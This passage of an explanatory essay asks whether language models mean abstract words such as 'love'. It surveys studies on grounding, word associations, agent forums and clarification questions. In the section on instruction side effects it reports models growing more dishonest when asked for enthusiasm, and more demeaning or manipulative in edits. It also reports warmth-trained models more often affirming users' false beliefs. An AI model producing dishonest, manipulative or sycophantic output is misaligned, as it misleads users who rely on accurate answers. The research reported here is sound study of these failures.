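If this reply works, a model can refer to love without having loved anyone. But its word gets its reference from the community's use, so that reference can't be more definite than the community's own. The two friends who disagree about the neighbour and her husband might both have written about such marriages online, and a model trained on their writing would inherit their disagreement along with the word.

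### What blind people know about colour

Locke told a story about a studious blind man who, after much reading and many explanations from friends, announced that he now understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that words can't give people a simple idea, such as the idea of a colour, if their senses have never supplied it.

Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this view in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). People born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars would. The two groups also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations. The blind participants evidently understood that a banana's colour comes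 from the kind of thing it is, that a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, and that a car's colour is largely the buyer's choice.

In an earlier study of what people know about animals' appearance, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe. If blind people had mainly memorised descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. Blind people seemed instead to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

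These results count against the premise that people must experience something to mean it. A woman born blind who says that her sister's car is red is talking about the colour red, and she may know a good deal about what follows from something being red. She learned much of this through language, so a model could in principle learn something similar that way.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A blind person can peel the banana, ride in the car and ask a friend which of two shirts matches her trousers. She has chosen things for their looks or feel, which makes it easier to understand why cars come in many colours. She lacks one kind of experience but can relate it to many others she has had. If a model has no experience at all, it lacks love and also the fear, comfort and longing that might help explain love.

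An adult who has never fallen in love is a closer comparison. Such a person can follow a romantic novel, recognise a friend's infatuation and give sensible advice about it. We would probably say that they know what "in love" means. But they have probably loved a parent or a friend, and wanted something they couldn't have, so the human cases show how much language can add to other experience, not what it can achieve without any.

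### Four things that come to mind

Researchers can at least compare how people and models use abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied experiential grounding, the tie between a word's meaning and perception, feeling or action. They gave 21 language models tasks that psychologists had already given to people.

In one task, a model received an abstract noun and had to list four associations, situations or properties as spontaneously as possible. The instructions gave the example "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". The researchers then sorted the answers into categories. "Hug" counts as something people can perceive, "friends" as social, "joy" as an inner state, and "sun" as a verbal association, because its theme is only loosely linked to sympathy. Each model did the task ten times for each of 293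 nouns.

For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each category, then used a correlation across all the nouns to check whether those with a high share for people also had a high share for the model. Overall averages can match even when the shares for individual nouns differ. Suppose people mention inner states in 60% of their answers for "grief" and 10% for "theory", while a model does so in 10% for "grief" and 60% for "theory". Both average 35%, but the model mentions inner states mostly for the wrong word.

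The second task came from a study in which people wrote clues to help a partner guess a word. The clues for "dejected" included "slumped" and "feel hopeless". Models wrote five clues for each of 236 abstract words, and the researchers sorted the clues into a different set of categories.

In a third task, models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, morality, social content and time. For each dimension, they gave a score from 1 to 7 for how far they agreed with a statement such as "I relate this word with human emotion".

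| Average correlation with people | Four properties | Five clues | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the task | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| One group of people with another (estimated) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

In the first task, the models gave far more verbal associations than people did and mentioned inner states and emotions far less. At a correlation of 0.37, the model's pattern accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the human one. The models' ratings were much closer to people's. Chlapanis and colleagues give the human figure for ratings as 0.89 in their main text but as about 0.78 in their appendices, and the best models almost matched the lower figure.

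Another language model sorted the answers in the first two tasks, which could have distorted the results. But when the researchers re-sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the correlations in the first task changed by only about 0.01 on average.

### Volunteering and recognising

The results differ because a rating question names the dimension and the other tasks don't. A person asked to give four words about justice may write "court", "judge", "law" and "scales", and still agree, when asked, that injustice makes people angry. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the emotional and social side of abstract words when a question mentions it, but don't use it as people do when answering freely.

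The models may also have treated the task differently. Companies train them to give informative answers, and a model that answers "justice" with "court" may be giving the kind of answer that usually satisfies users. The people in the first study worked with German words, while the models received English translations. These differences could explain part of the gap, but the second study used English throughout and produced much the same result.

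The researchers' figures suggest that the gap between models and people is larger for abstract words but not limited to them, although the researchers regard it as specific to abstract words. On the 119 concrete words in the clue-writing study, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.53. These are higher than for abstract words but still far below the agreement between groups of people, which was over 0.9.

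Larger models did no better at producing properties. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, had the best score in the first task, and the far smaller Qwen3 8B nearly matched it. Training on images didn't obviously help either. Qwen3 8B scored 0.37, and the version that also handles images scored 0.27. This is only one pair of models, but it doesn't support the idea that images supply what language models are missing.

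Chlapanis and colleagues think that more text and bigger models will probably not close the gap. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have since released more capable ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in the study, but this is only weak evidence that the newer models would give similar results, because they also differ in how companies train them.

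### Compared with whom?

The human figures of 0.97 and 0.91 measure how closely the average of one group would match the average of another group of the same size. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each person, so groups can agree closely even when their members list different things.

A standard formula shows how large this effect is. If r is the typical correlation between two individuals, the correlation between the averages of two groups of N people is:

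group correlation = N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

About 30 people responded to each word in the clue-writing study. The groups would correlate at 0.91 even if individuals correlated with each other at only about 0.25. By the same reasoning, one person's clues would correlate with the average of 30 other people's at about 0.48. The best model reached 0.36 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.28. This rough calculation treats all participants and all categories alike, but it suggests that models match the group average somewhat less well than a typical individual does, and that the gap is much smaller than a comparison with 0.91 implies.

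Asking more people brings their average answer closer to that of the wider population. But when Chlapanis and colleagues ran one small model 100 times instead of ten, the correlation between its answers and people's rose only from about 0.31 to 0.32. Running a model 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people once. Using 21 models is also not equivalent to asking 21 independent people, because the models' answers were much more similar to each other than to the human answers.

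### Senses, feelings and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings matched best on features of meaning that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They matched less well on sensory features, and worst on features to do with movement, such as which part of the body a person uses. Models trained on images came closer to people on visual features.

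The newer models in *The Grounding Gap* did better on the senses. Claude Opus 4.6 correlated with people at 0.87 on sensory dimensions and 0.78 on emotion and other inner dimensions. Correlations for movement were still low, at 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All 21 models, large and small, scored between 0.58 and 0.84 on the inner and social dimensions. Missing experience alone therefore can't explain why models do worse on movement, since it should make feelings just as hard. Models probably do better on feelings because people write a lot about what makes them happy or ashamed, and much less about which muscles they use to sit down. A model can therefore learn from text alone that "love" is a strongly emotional word.

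### Is love more like longing or pride?

In the studies of penguins and finches, people judged which of two animals was more like a third. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 openly available models to make the same kind of judgement about 128 everyday objects. They used 35,000 answers from each model to map the objects, placing similar ones close together. They then rotated and rescaled each map to fit one based on people's judgements, and measured how much of the human arrangement it reproduced. The best model scored 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match.

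The researchers repeated the procedure with 213 emotion words, including "love", "dread" and "rage". Models trained to follow instructions again matched people better than models trained only to continue text, and the estimated advantage was larger for emotions than for objects. Part of this advantage may come from answering the question properly, since a model trained only to continue text may not treat it as a question.

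For objects, training on images did not improve the models' match with people, and it was associated with a slightly worse match once Studdiford and colleagues allowed for other differences between the models. They also tested fastText, a much simpler program that gives each word a fixed position based on how it is used in text. It matched people notably well, but GPT-5.4 did worse than some much weaker models. A human-like map of similarities therefore seems to require neither experience nor much intelligence. Two people can also have quite different maps and still both know what a penguin is, so a model's imperfect map of emotions is not strong evidence that it means something else by "love".

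### A colour for hope

People's colour associations vary more for abstract words, as the guessing game with "fairness" showed. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) compared colour associations in people and machines using a game board with 480 coloured squares. They asked 316 people to choose squares for words from a list of 100, and also tested 162 models that match images with text. These models have learned from pictures as well as captions, and are not the kind of language model people talk to.

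People and models chose similar colours for "banana" and "pumpkin". For "danger" and "rage", people most often chose red, while the models most often chose a greyish blue. The models chose the same greyish blue for "hope", for which people most often chose green. Most of the participants spoke Spanish, in which green is the traditional colour of hope, so part of the mismatch for "hope" may be cultural.

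Many models also chose the greyish blue square when the researchers gave them meaningless input, including invented words such as "Glimborp". The models probably had no particular association with "hope" and fell back on a default. Some of their matches with people may therefore be luck. For "peace", for example, the models chose the same square that people chose most often.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe the models' performance on abstract words as a collapse, which is too strong for the models' first choices of colour. On the words the researchers classed as subjective, such as "hope" and "shame", individual people fell outside the range expected from everyone else's answers 19% of the time. Two of the six families of models did so 13% and 18% of the time, and the other four 26% to 31%. When people's answers are widely scattered, however, a model can fall within the human range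 by choosing a bland colour near the middle of the board, even if that choice reflects no association with the word. The models did worse when the researchers compared each model's five best colours with all the human answers.

### Grief on a website for machines

All these tests use isolated words. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares how AI agents and people used the same words in discussions of the same topics. The agents were language models that people had set up to post and reply without approving each message. The comparison was possible because Moltbook, a website for AI agents that opened in January 2026, imitates the discussion site Reddit. The study uses about 74,000 posts and comments from Moltbook and 190,000 from Reddit, collected over two weeks.

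The researchers chose 15 characteristic words for each of five topics, such as "grief" and "anxiety" for a forum where people unburden themselves. They used a program to represent each use of a word as a point that depends on the surrounding text, then measured the distance between the average point on Moltbook and the average point on Reddit.

| Forum | Distance between agents' and people's uses |
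|---|---|
| Personal disclosure | 0.35 |
| Philosophy | 0.24 |
| Technology | 0.17 |
| Consciousness | 0.08 |
| Trading | 0.08 |

The gap was largest where people talk about their own troubles. Agents there also used the emotional words more uniformly than people did. Across all five forums, agents used "I" 72% less than people did, and their posts contained 64% less negative emotion.

The argument from missing experience could explain this gap, but it doesn't fit the results from the forum on consciousness. If agents have no experience, they should have as much trouble with "consciousness" as with "grief", yet they used that forum's vocabulary almost exactly as people did. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text contains plenty of philosophy of mind. People on such a forum mostly argue about theories, which anyone who has read enough can do, whereas people on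 the other forum describe their own recent experiences. The gap may therefore depend less on which words the agents use than on whether people normally use those words to describe their own experiences.

The distances also depend on more than meaning, because a widow writing about her husband's funeral and an agent writing about grief in general will surround the word "grief" with different text, even if both use it correctly. The researchers had no data on which models the agents ran on or how much their owners had told them what to say. When the researchers limited the influence of the busiest accounts, the gap for personal disclosure shrank but remained the largest.

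### Emotions inside a model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. Chlapanis and colleagues studied two small open models from Google, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of them active at once. To find features linked to emotion, they gave the models sentences with the last word missing and recorded which features were active just before the missing word. One sentence described friends who hide and then jump out on your birthday, and it ended just before the word "surprise".

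For most of the dimensions in the rating task, the best feature's activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. When the researchers strengthened a feature linked to inner states in the smaller model, the model produced 9.4% more properties of that kind. These small models therefore had some of the relevant information, even though they rarely used it when they listed properties. But the features also responded to words outside their category, so they didn't represent emotion alone.

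Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Chlapanis and colleagues report that the study used a similar approach and found patterns of activity in the model that correspond to particular emotions. This counts against the idea that a model has only the word "grief".

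These studies can't show whether a model feels anything, because they measure how it uses and represents words, and a system might do either well or badly with or without feelings. A model needs some representation of grief to predict what a bereaved character in a story will say next, whether or not it feels anything, so finding one in Claude doesn't show that Claude grieves. Poor results on the other tests don't show that models lack feelings, since a person who answers "court" and "law" for "justice", or chooses grey for "hope", may have strong feelings about both justice and hope.

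## What goes wrong when a request to an AI system turns on such a word?

A son asks a language model to "write a loving message to my father". He needs a message he would be willing to send, so he cares about how the word "loving" changes the text. He doesn't need the model to feel anything, or even to mean exactly what he means by "love".

In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) use the term "operational semantics" for how adding a word to an instruction changes a model's output. To find the operational semantics of "loving", you could ask a model for "a message to my father" and "a loving message to my father" and compare the results. The second will probably be warmer. If it also includes a fond memory of a fishing trip that never happened, the word has had an effect you didn't want.

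### Predicting side effects

Jones and colleagues wanted to find such effects without reading the outputs for every word and every possible side effect, so they first worked out which words affect a model in similar ways.

Suppose the model has written an enthusiastic article about cats. Inside the model, each piece of a request is a list of numbers. The researchers went back to the plain request, "write an article about cats", and calculated which small change to its numbers would do most to make the enthusiastic article likely:

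effect of the word w = gradient of log p(o | x)

Here x is the plain request, o is the text the model wrote when the request included w, and p(o | x) is the probability of that text given the plain request. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the numbers raises this probability fastest. Jones and colleagues averaged the gradient over 100 requests so that it would reflect the word "enthusiastic" rather than the topic of a particular request, such as cats.

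Two words have similar effects if their directions are close. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, although the second is twice as long. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, Jones and colleagues counted two words as similar above 0.98 and dissimilar below −0.5, and ignored everything in between. They called the resulting table the model's thesaurus.

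The researchers then asked people, for example, "If you ask for an enthusiastic text, would you expect it to be more dishonest, be surprised if it was, or neither?" Three people judged each pair of words, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. To save money, the researchers asked about only 1,260 of some 27,000 possible pairs, those that the models' thesauruses marked as similar or dissimilar.

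We can predict failures where the two tables disagree. If "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" have similar effects on the model but people don't expect enthusiastic text to be dishonest, asking for enthusiasm should have the unwanted side effect of making the text more dishonest. If people expect a "thorough" text to be more detailed but "thorough" and "detailed" have dissimilar effects on the model, asking for thoroughness should fail to add detail.

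### "Enthusiastic" and "dishonest"

To test the predictions, Jones and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, another small open model, write articles, letters and other pieces with and without each word. GPT-4 then judged which text in each pair had more of the predicted quality, and ties counted against the prediction. For comparison, the researchers also tested pairs that they chose from people's expectations alone, ignoring the model's thesaurus. The predictions came true this often:

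| Predicted failure | Llama 3 8B, clashing pairs | Llama 3 8B, comparison pairs | Mistral 7B, clashing pairs | Mistral 7B, comparison pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word adds a quality people don't expect | 79.7% | 48.1% | 66.5% | 36.6% |
| The word weakens a quality people do expect | 28.0% | 12.2% | 29.8% | 6.6% |

If a word had no effect on a quality, the judge would choose each text about half the time, apart from ties. So 80% is good evidence of a side effect, while 48% is no evidence of one. Predictions that a word would weaken a quality were wrong more often than right, so either weakening is rarer or the method is worse at finding it.

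Some side effects appeared in most comparisons. When the request included "enthusiastic", Llama 3 8B's text was more dishonest than the plain version in 97% of comparisons. In a separate task, the models edited their own answers to ethical questions. Llama's "humorous" edits were more demeaning in 100% of comparisons, and Mistral's edits in support of the "value of freedom", a phrase from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models, were more manipulative in 85%. Developers can train a model on such edits, so a side effect of one word could become part of the model's general behavior.

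The judge, GPT-4, only compared two texts at a time, so the figure of 97% doesn't mean that nearly every enthusiastic article contained a lie. In one example, the plain article introduced the James Webb Space Telescope, while the enthusiastic one promised to blow the reader's mind and hinted at life on Mars. GPT-4 was a reasonably good judge. In a sample of 200 comparisons, when all three human judges agreed, GPT-4 agreed with them 97% of the time. But some of the qualities it judged are matters of taste. An "imaginative" memo about carbon emissions, with a sun as bright as "a thousand twinkling fairy lights", counted as more obnoxious than the plain memo, though some managers might prefer it.

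Jones and colleagues also didn't ask people to do the same writing. A comedian asked to make an answer about an ethical dilemma funny might also end up mocking someone. So the results show that these models' texts departed from what people expect of a word, but not that human writers would have met those expectations.

### Side effects in newer models

Both models were small and are now old. Two 2026 studies tested somewhat newer models on related questions, but neither included the companies' largest models.

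In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected the style words that researchers use to instruct conversational systems. About half of the 342 systems used only one such word. The team then told GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B to be "concise", "friendly" or one of ten other styles, and had Qwen3-8B compare the replies with replies written without the word. Qwen3-8B rated the concise replies more expert only 25.6% of the time and more helpful only 23.2%, where 50% would mean no difference.

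This isn't necessarily a misunderstanding, because a short reply has less room to show expertise. Still, someone who asks for a concise answer may not expect it to show less expertise. Asking for both qualities didn't always help. Llama's replies were more concise than plain ones 81% of the time when it was told to be "concise", but only 48% of the time when it was told to be "concise and expert", though they did gain expertise. In three of the five combinations that Cho and colleagues examined closely, however, naming both qualities strengthened both. A son who asks for a loving and short message may or may not get both.

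Words of degree are easier to study because their effects can be measured in numbers. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, using one of ten words, such as "slightly" or "considerably", to indicate how much more. The model then chose what percentage of their time to allot. It chose 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", 45% for "moderately", and 70% for "drastically" and "dramatically".

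When the request also gave the current percentage, the word often mattered less than that number. From a starting point of 0% or 5%, strong words led to figures about 40 percentage points higher than weak words did. From 75%, all ten words led to 80%. This is partly reasonable, since there is less room to increase something already at 75%. But at that point, a user's choice between "slightly" and "drastically" would have made no difference. The study shows how coarse the model's distinctions were, but it can't show how far they were from human ones, because Tabach set the expected order of the words himself and hasn't yet compared the model with people.

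In the version without a current percentage, "slightly more" had no definite answer. A person given that instruction might well have asked what the current percentage was.

### Who asks, and who does the correcting?

A friend helping the son with his message would probably ask what his father is like. People check and repair their understanding as they talk, but in 2024 Omar Shaikh, Kristina Gligorić and others found that language models rarely did so. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations with OpenAI's models, from a collection called WildChat, and with Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compared them with conversations from MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person played the assistant.

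Users of the AI systems clarified something in 6% of their messages, while the systems did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the systems did, compared with 1.7 times as many when the assistant was human. Instead of asking, the AI systems gave more than the user had requested in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

The human assistants asked for clarification as rarely as the AI systems did, in 2% of messages. But corrections and reworded requests made up about 23% of users' messages to the AI systems, compared with 7% of their messages to human assistants. The tasks differed across the collections, so harder requests may explain some of the difference. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions by returning users began with another attempt at something they had asked for in the previous half hour.

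Starting with a rough description and letting the listener help may also work less well with an AI system. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), people described words for others to guess, as in the party game Taboo. Small language models guessed worse from descriptions people wrote on the spot than from descriptions people had time to think about. Human guessers can work with a hurried description because the describer keeps refining it, but the models received it as finished text.

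Trouble early in a conversation predicts more trouble later. In WildChat, 12% of users' first replies signalled a misunderstanding. When the first reply did, the next one did too 30% of the time. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. A user who has corrected the system once may therefore still be misunderstood. The first misunderstanding didn't necessarily cause the second, since some requests are hard throughout and some users are hard to please.

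GPT-4o-mini classified the messages. Its labels matched the researchers' fairly well on a sample of 108 messages, but only seven of those were clarifications, so the small percentages for clarification are rough. The logs also show only the misunderstandings that users noticed and mentioned, so if the son gives up without saying why and writes the message himself, his conversation looks like a success.

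### A test of when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called Rifts from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the request alone whether the user would go on to correct the system, clarify something, ask for more or do none of these. They kept the requests that the model classified correctly with the most confidence. If a user was likely to correct or clarify, the system under test should ask a clarifying question. If the user was likely to ask for more, it should offer a follow-up. Otherwise it should just answer.

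| What the user was likely to do next | Example of a request | How often the models responded as the benchmark wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more | Suggest a short name for a technical blog | 1.6% |
| Correct the system | "I need to remove a heart" | 2.0% |
| Clarify something | "What causes tailbone pain?" | 3.1% |
| None of these | Choose between two versions of a slogan | 96.1% |

The seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% overall. Random choice among the three responses would score 33%. In effect, the models nearly always answered without a question or follow-up. A system that always did so would score about 24%, because that share of the requests in the final test needed neither.

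Whether this was wrong depends on the request. Nobody can help remove a heart without knowing whether it is in a photograph, a computer game or a person's chest. But a system could reasonably answer the question about tailbone pain by listing the common causes and saying when to see a doctor, and that answer would count as a failure on Rifts. The predictions behind the benchmark were also only modestly accurate. The model that made them scored 0.61 on ordinary WildChat conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

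Newer models differ more from each other in how often they ask clarifying questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks with some information missing, and let them question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These tasks are too unlike Rifts for a direct comparison, but the old pattern of almost never asking clearly no longer holds for every model.

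When the models did ask, they often asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points. For tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed was 78% if the models received the information a tenth of the way through, 44% if they received it halfway through, and 39% if they received it 70% of the way through. It was 40% if they never received it.

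A message to a father is a much smaller job. If the model guesses wrong, the son loses a minute reading the draft, and the draft may help him see what he wants. A wrong guess does more harm if the model writes to forty relatives and sends the messages itself.

### A puzzle with GPT-4.1

A system can ask questions and still not use the answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a puzzle similar to the tangram puzzle. A helper could see a target pattern made from four patterned pieces and had to get a worker to pick those pieces out of 24 and arrange them to match. Each of the four rounds used the same four pieces in a new arrangement. Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half as helpers and half as workers. In half of the games, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

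Some results resembled those from pairs of people. Pairs succeeded more often when the helper could see the worker's progress, and in those games human helpers used fewer words as the rounds went on. But their success rate did not improve with practice.

GPT-4.1 also adopted little of its partner's wording. People shortened their descriptions to "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". People adapted to GPT-4.1 instead. When its messages included the pieces' identification numbers, some people began giving instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0", although they then had to keep track of the numbers.

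Pairs of people usually check more when they can't see each other's work. When people worked with GPT-4.1, both made fewer clarifications and repairs in that condition. When one worker asked, "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and went straight on to the next piece. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because it helped so little.

In another game, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to repeat the correction. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting. A human worker might also have been unsure whether the new pattern needed the same rotation, but could have asked.

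The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and compared them with pairs of people from earlier research, not with new pairs doing the same task. Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings apply to GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that the benchmark treats clarification as a means of solving the puzzle and doesn't score it separately. So a pair that never asks anything can still do well.

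Poelitz and colleagues doubt that people and language models should aim for mutual knowledge, such as Ann and Bob had of the teapot on their table. A model can produce all the usual signs of mutual knowledge without having it. For example, it may call a piece "the spiral" only because the word is already in the conversation. The benchmark therefore tests whether the two can coordinate their actions.

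This seems a sensible aim for the son as well. He needs less fuss in the next draft and the one after that. He doesn't need the model to know that he knows that it knows his father dislikes fuss. But mutual knowledge also lets people know when they can stop checking. The person who had corrected the rotation assumed the matter was settled, as they could have with most human partners, and had to correct it again.

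### Three ways to get a loving message wrong

Suppose the model writes, "Dad, you are my hero, my rock and my guiding star," and continues like this for three paragraphs, and the son deletes it. At least three different failures could have produced this message.

The model's idea of a loving message may differ from most people's. Perhaps it associates "loving" with grand declarations, so that more declarations always count as more loving. Most other people would then also find the message overdone.

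Or the model may know what most people mean by "loving" but not what this son means. Many fathers would be delighted to be called a guiding star, but this one has never said "I love you" and shows his affection by checking the tyre pressure on his son's car. A message his son would call loving might thank him for the tyres and ask when he is free for lunch.

Or the model may understand what the son wants and still do something else. Even if he has explained about the tyres and the model can repeat his explanation accurately, its training may have made effusive messages so likely that it writes another one.

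A few further tests could help to tell these apart:

| Test | Different conception | Common conception, but not the son's | Understands, but does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the message to other people | Most don't find it loving | Most find it loving | Could go either way |
| Ask the model to rank several messages by how loving they are | Its ranking differs from most people's | Its ranking matches most people's but not the son's | Its ranking matches the son's once he has explained |
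| Explain how this family shows love and ask for another draft | The draft may improve, but other users get the same fault | The draft improves | The fault remains, although the model can describe what he wants |

The rankings help because they test the model's judgement separately from its writing, but they aren't conclusive. In the studies of abstract words, models rated how emotional words are roughly as people do, but seldom mentioned emotions unprompted. Similarly, a model could recognise a loving message but be unable to write one. Whether it then lacks part of the conception or has that part and doesn't use it depends partly on how much we include in having a conception.

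Jones and colleagues' results could mean either that a model has a different conception of a word or that it shares the common one but fails to act on it. Llama 3 8B may treat exaggeration as part of enthusiasm, or it may agree that an enthusiastic article should be honest and then exaggerate anyway. The researchers compared effects on the output and didn't look for their causes. Their method also can't show when a model has misunderstood a particular user, because it counts an expectation only when three people share it. If one person's idea of "loving" differed from the majority's, the human table would leave it out.

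There is better evidence that models fail to use information they have. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to be warmer without changing the content. The warmer models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions an average of 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap rose to 11 points when the user mentioned a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

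Training the models to be warm barely changed their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model. This suggests that they still had most of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it in some conversations. Training two of the models to be cold didn't produce the same increase in errors, so the additional training alone is unlikely to explain it. Telling two of the models to be warm, without training them to be, also increased their errors, but less consistently.

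Even this evidence has two possible explanations. The warm models may have a different conception of "warm" that includes agreement, or they may have a normal conception of it and agree with people out of habit. To find out, a researcher could show them two replies to a sad user, one that kindly corrects a mistake and one that kindly confirms it, and ask which is warmer. If a model rates them equally warm but still writes replies that confirm mistakes, the problem is probably its habit of agreeing rather than its conception of warmth.

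If a model's next draft is right once the user has explained what they meant, that is the most direct evidence that the model missed that particular user's meaning. Researchers can't tell from the logs how often this happens, because the logs record users' corrections but not whether anyone else would have been happy with the first answer. To measure it, they would have to show each rejected message to other people as well as to the person who asked for it.

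## What helps an AI system find the meaning a user intends?

The son had to delete three paragraphs about a guiding star because the model had no information about how his father shows affection, which is by checking tyres. The model could have asked about his father, shown the son its interpretation of "loving" before writing, or used a record of an earlier message he liked. The son could also have defined "loving" in his request. Each option takes someone's time, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

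### When a question is worth asking

Suppose p is the chance that the model's likeliest reading of a request is right. If the model acts on that reading, the user suffers a loss with probability 1 − p. If it asks first, the user pays a small cost every time. A question that would settle the matter is worth asking when:

(1 − p) × loss > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong draft would waste 10 minutes of the son's time and a question would take 1 minute. If p is 0.8, he loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average when the model guesses, so it should ask. If p is 0.95, he loses half a minute on average, so the model should write the message without asking. Guessing and asking take the same time on average when p is 0.9. If the model is about to send the message to forty relatives, and a mistake would mean 200 minutes of apologies, it should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure.

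The rule works only if the user can answer. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember users' preferences, allows for wrong answers. Its model counts the burden of one mistake as 1 and measures the burden of asking on the same scale. Asking and then doing what the user says beats the best guess if the burden of asking plus the user's error rate is lower than the guess's error rate. If the son's answer would mislead the model one time in ten, asking takes him 1 minute, and he loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 more minute to mistakes on average. At p = 0.8, asking is then no better than guessing. A system can do better by weighing the answer against what it already knew.

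The son may struggle to answer "What do you mean by loving?", just as the people Locke described struggled to explain "wisdom". But he could probably answer immediately if asked, "Would your father be embarrassed if you called him your hero?"

The answer also has to affect what the system does. The model could ask what make of car the son drives, but the message would be the same whatever the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents can tell such questions from useful ones. The agent has to make a plan, but some of the relevant facts are known only to a person. Each task is a mathematical optimisation problem, so a computer can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan, and nobody has to judge whether a question was sensible.

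### Asking or waiting for a correction

The rule above covers a simple case, in which the model either guesses or asks one decisive question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method. The system lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each intention might answer a question, and estimates how good its response would be after each answer. It asks the question only if the expected improvement in its response is worth the user's effort in answering.

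They tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where an agent had to cook for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about six percentage points worse.

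A system may not need to ask if the user can easily correct it. Suppose the son can fix a wrong draft by typing "less gushing", so that a mistake loses him only 2 minutes instead of 10. At p = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes, so a question that takes a minute is no longer worth asking. In a separate experiment with ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct wrong answers. With a small Llama model, their system then asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods they tried asked more questions.

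Giving a model more time to think was not a substitute for asking clarifying questions. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied a similar rule to the game Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule did at least as well as the best rules they tuned by hand for each task, which is useful because a confidence threshold that suits flight booking may be far too low for medicine.

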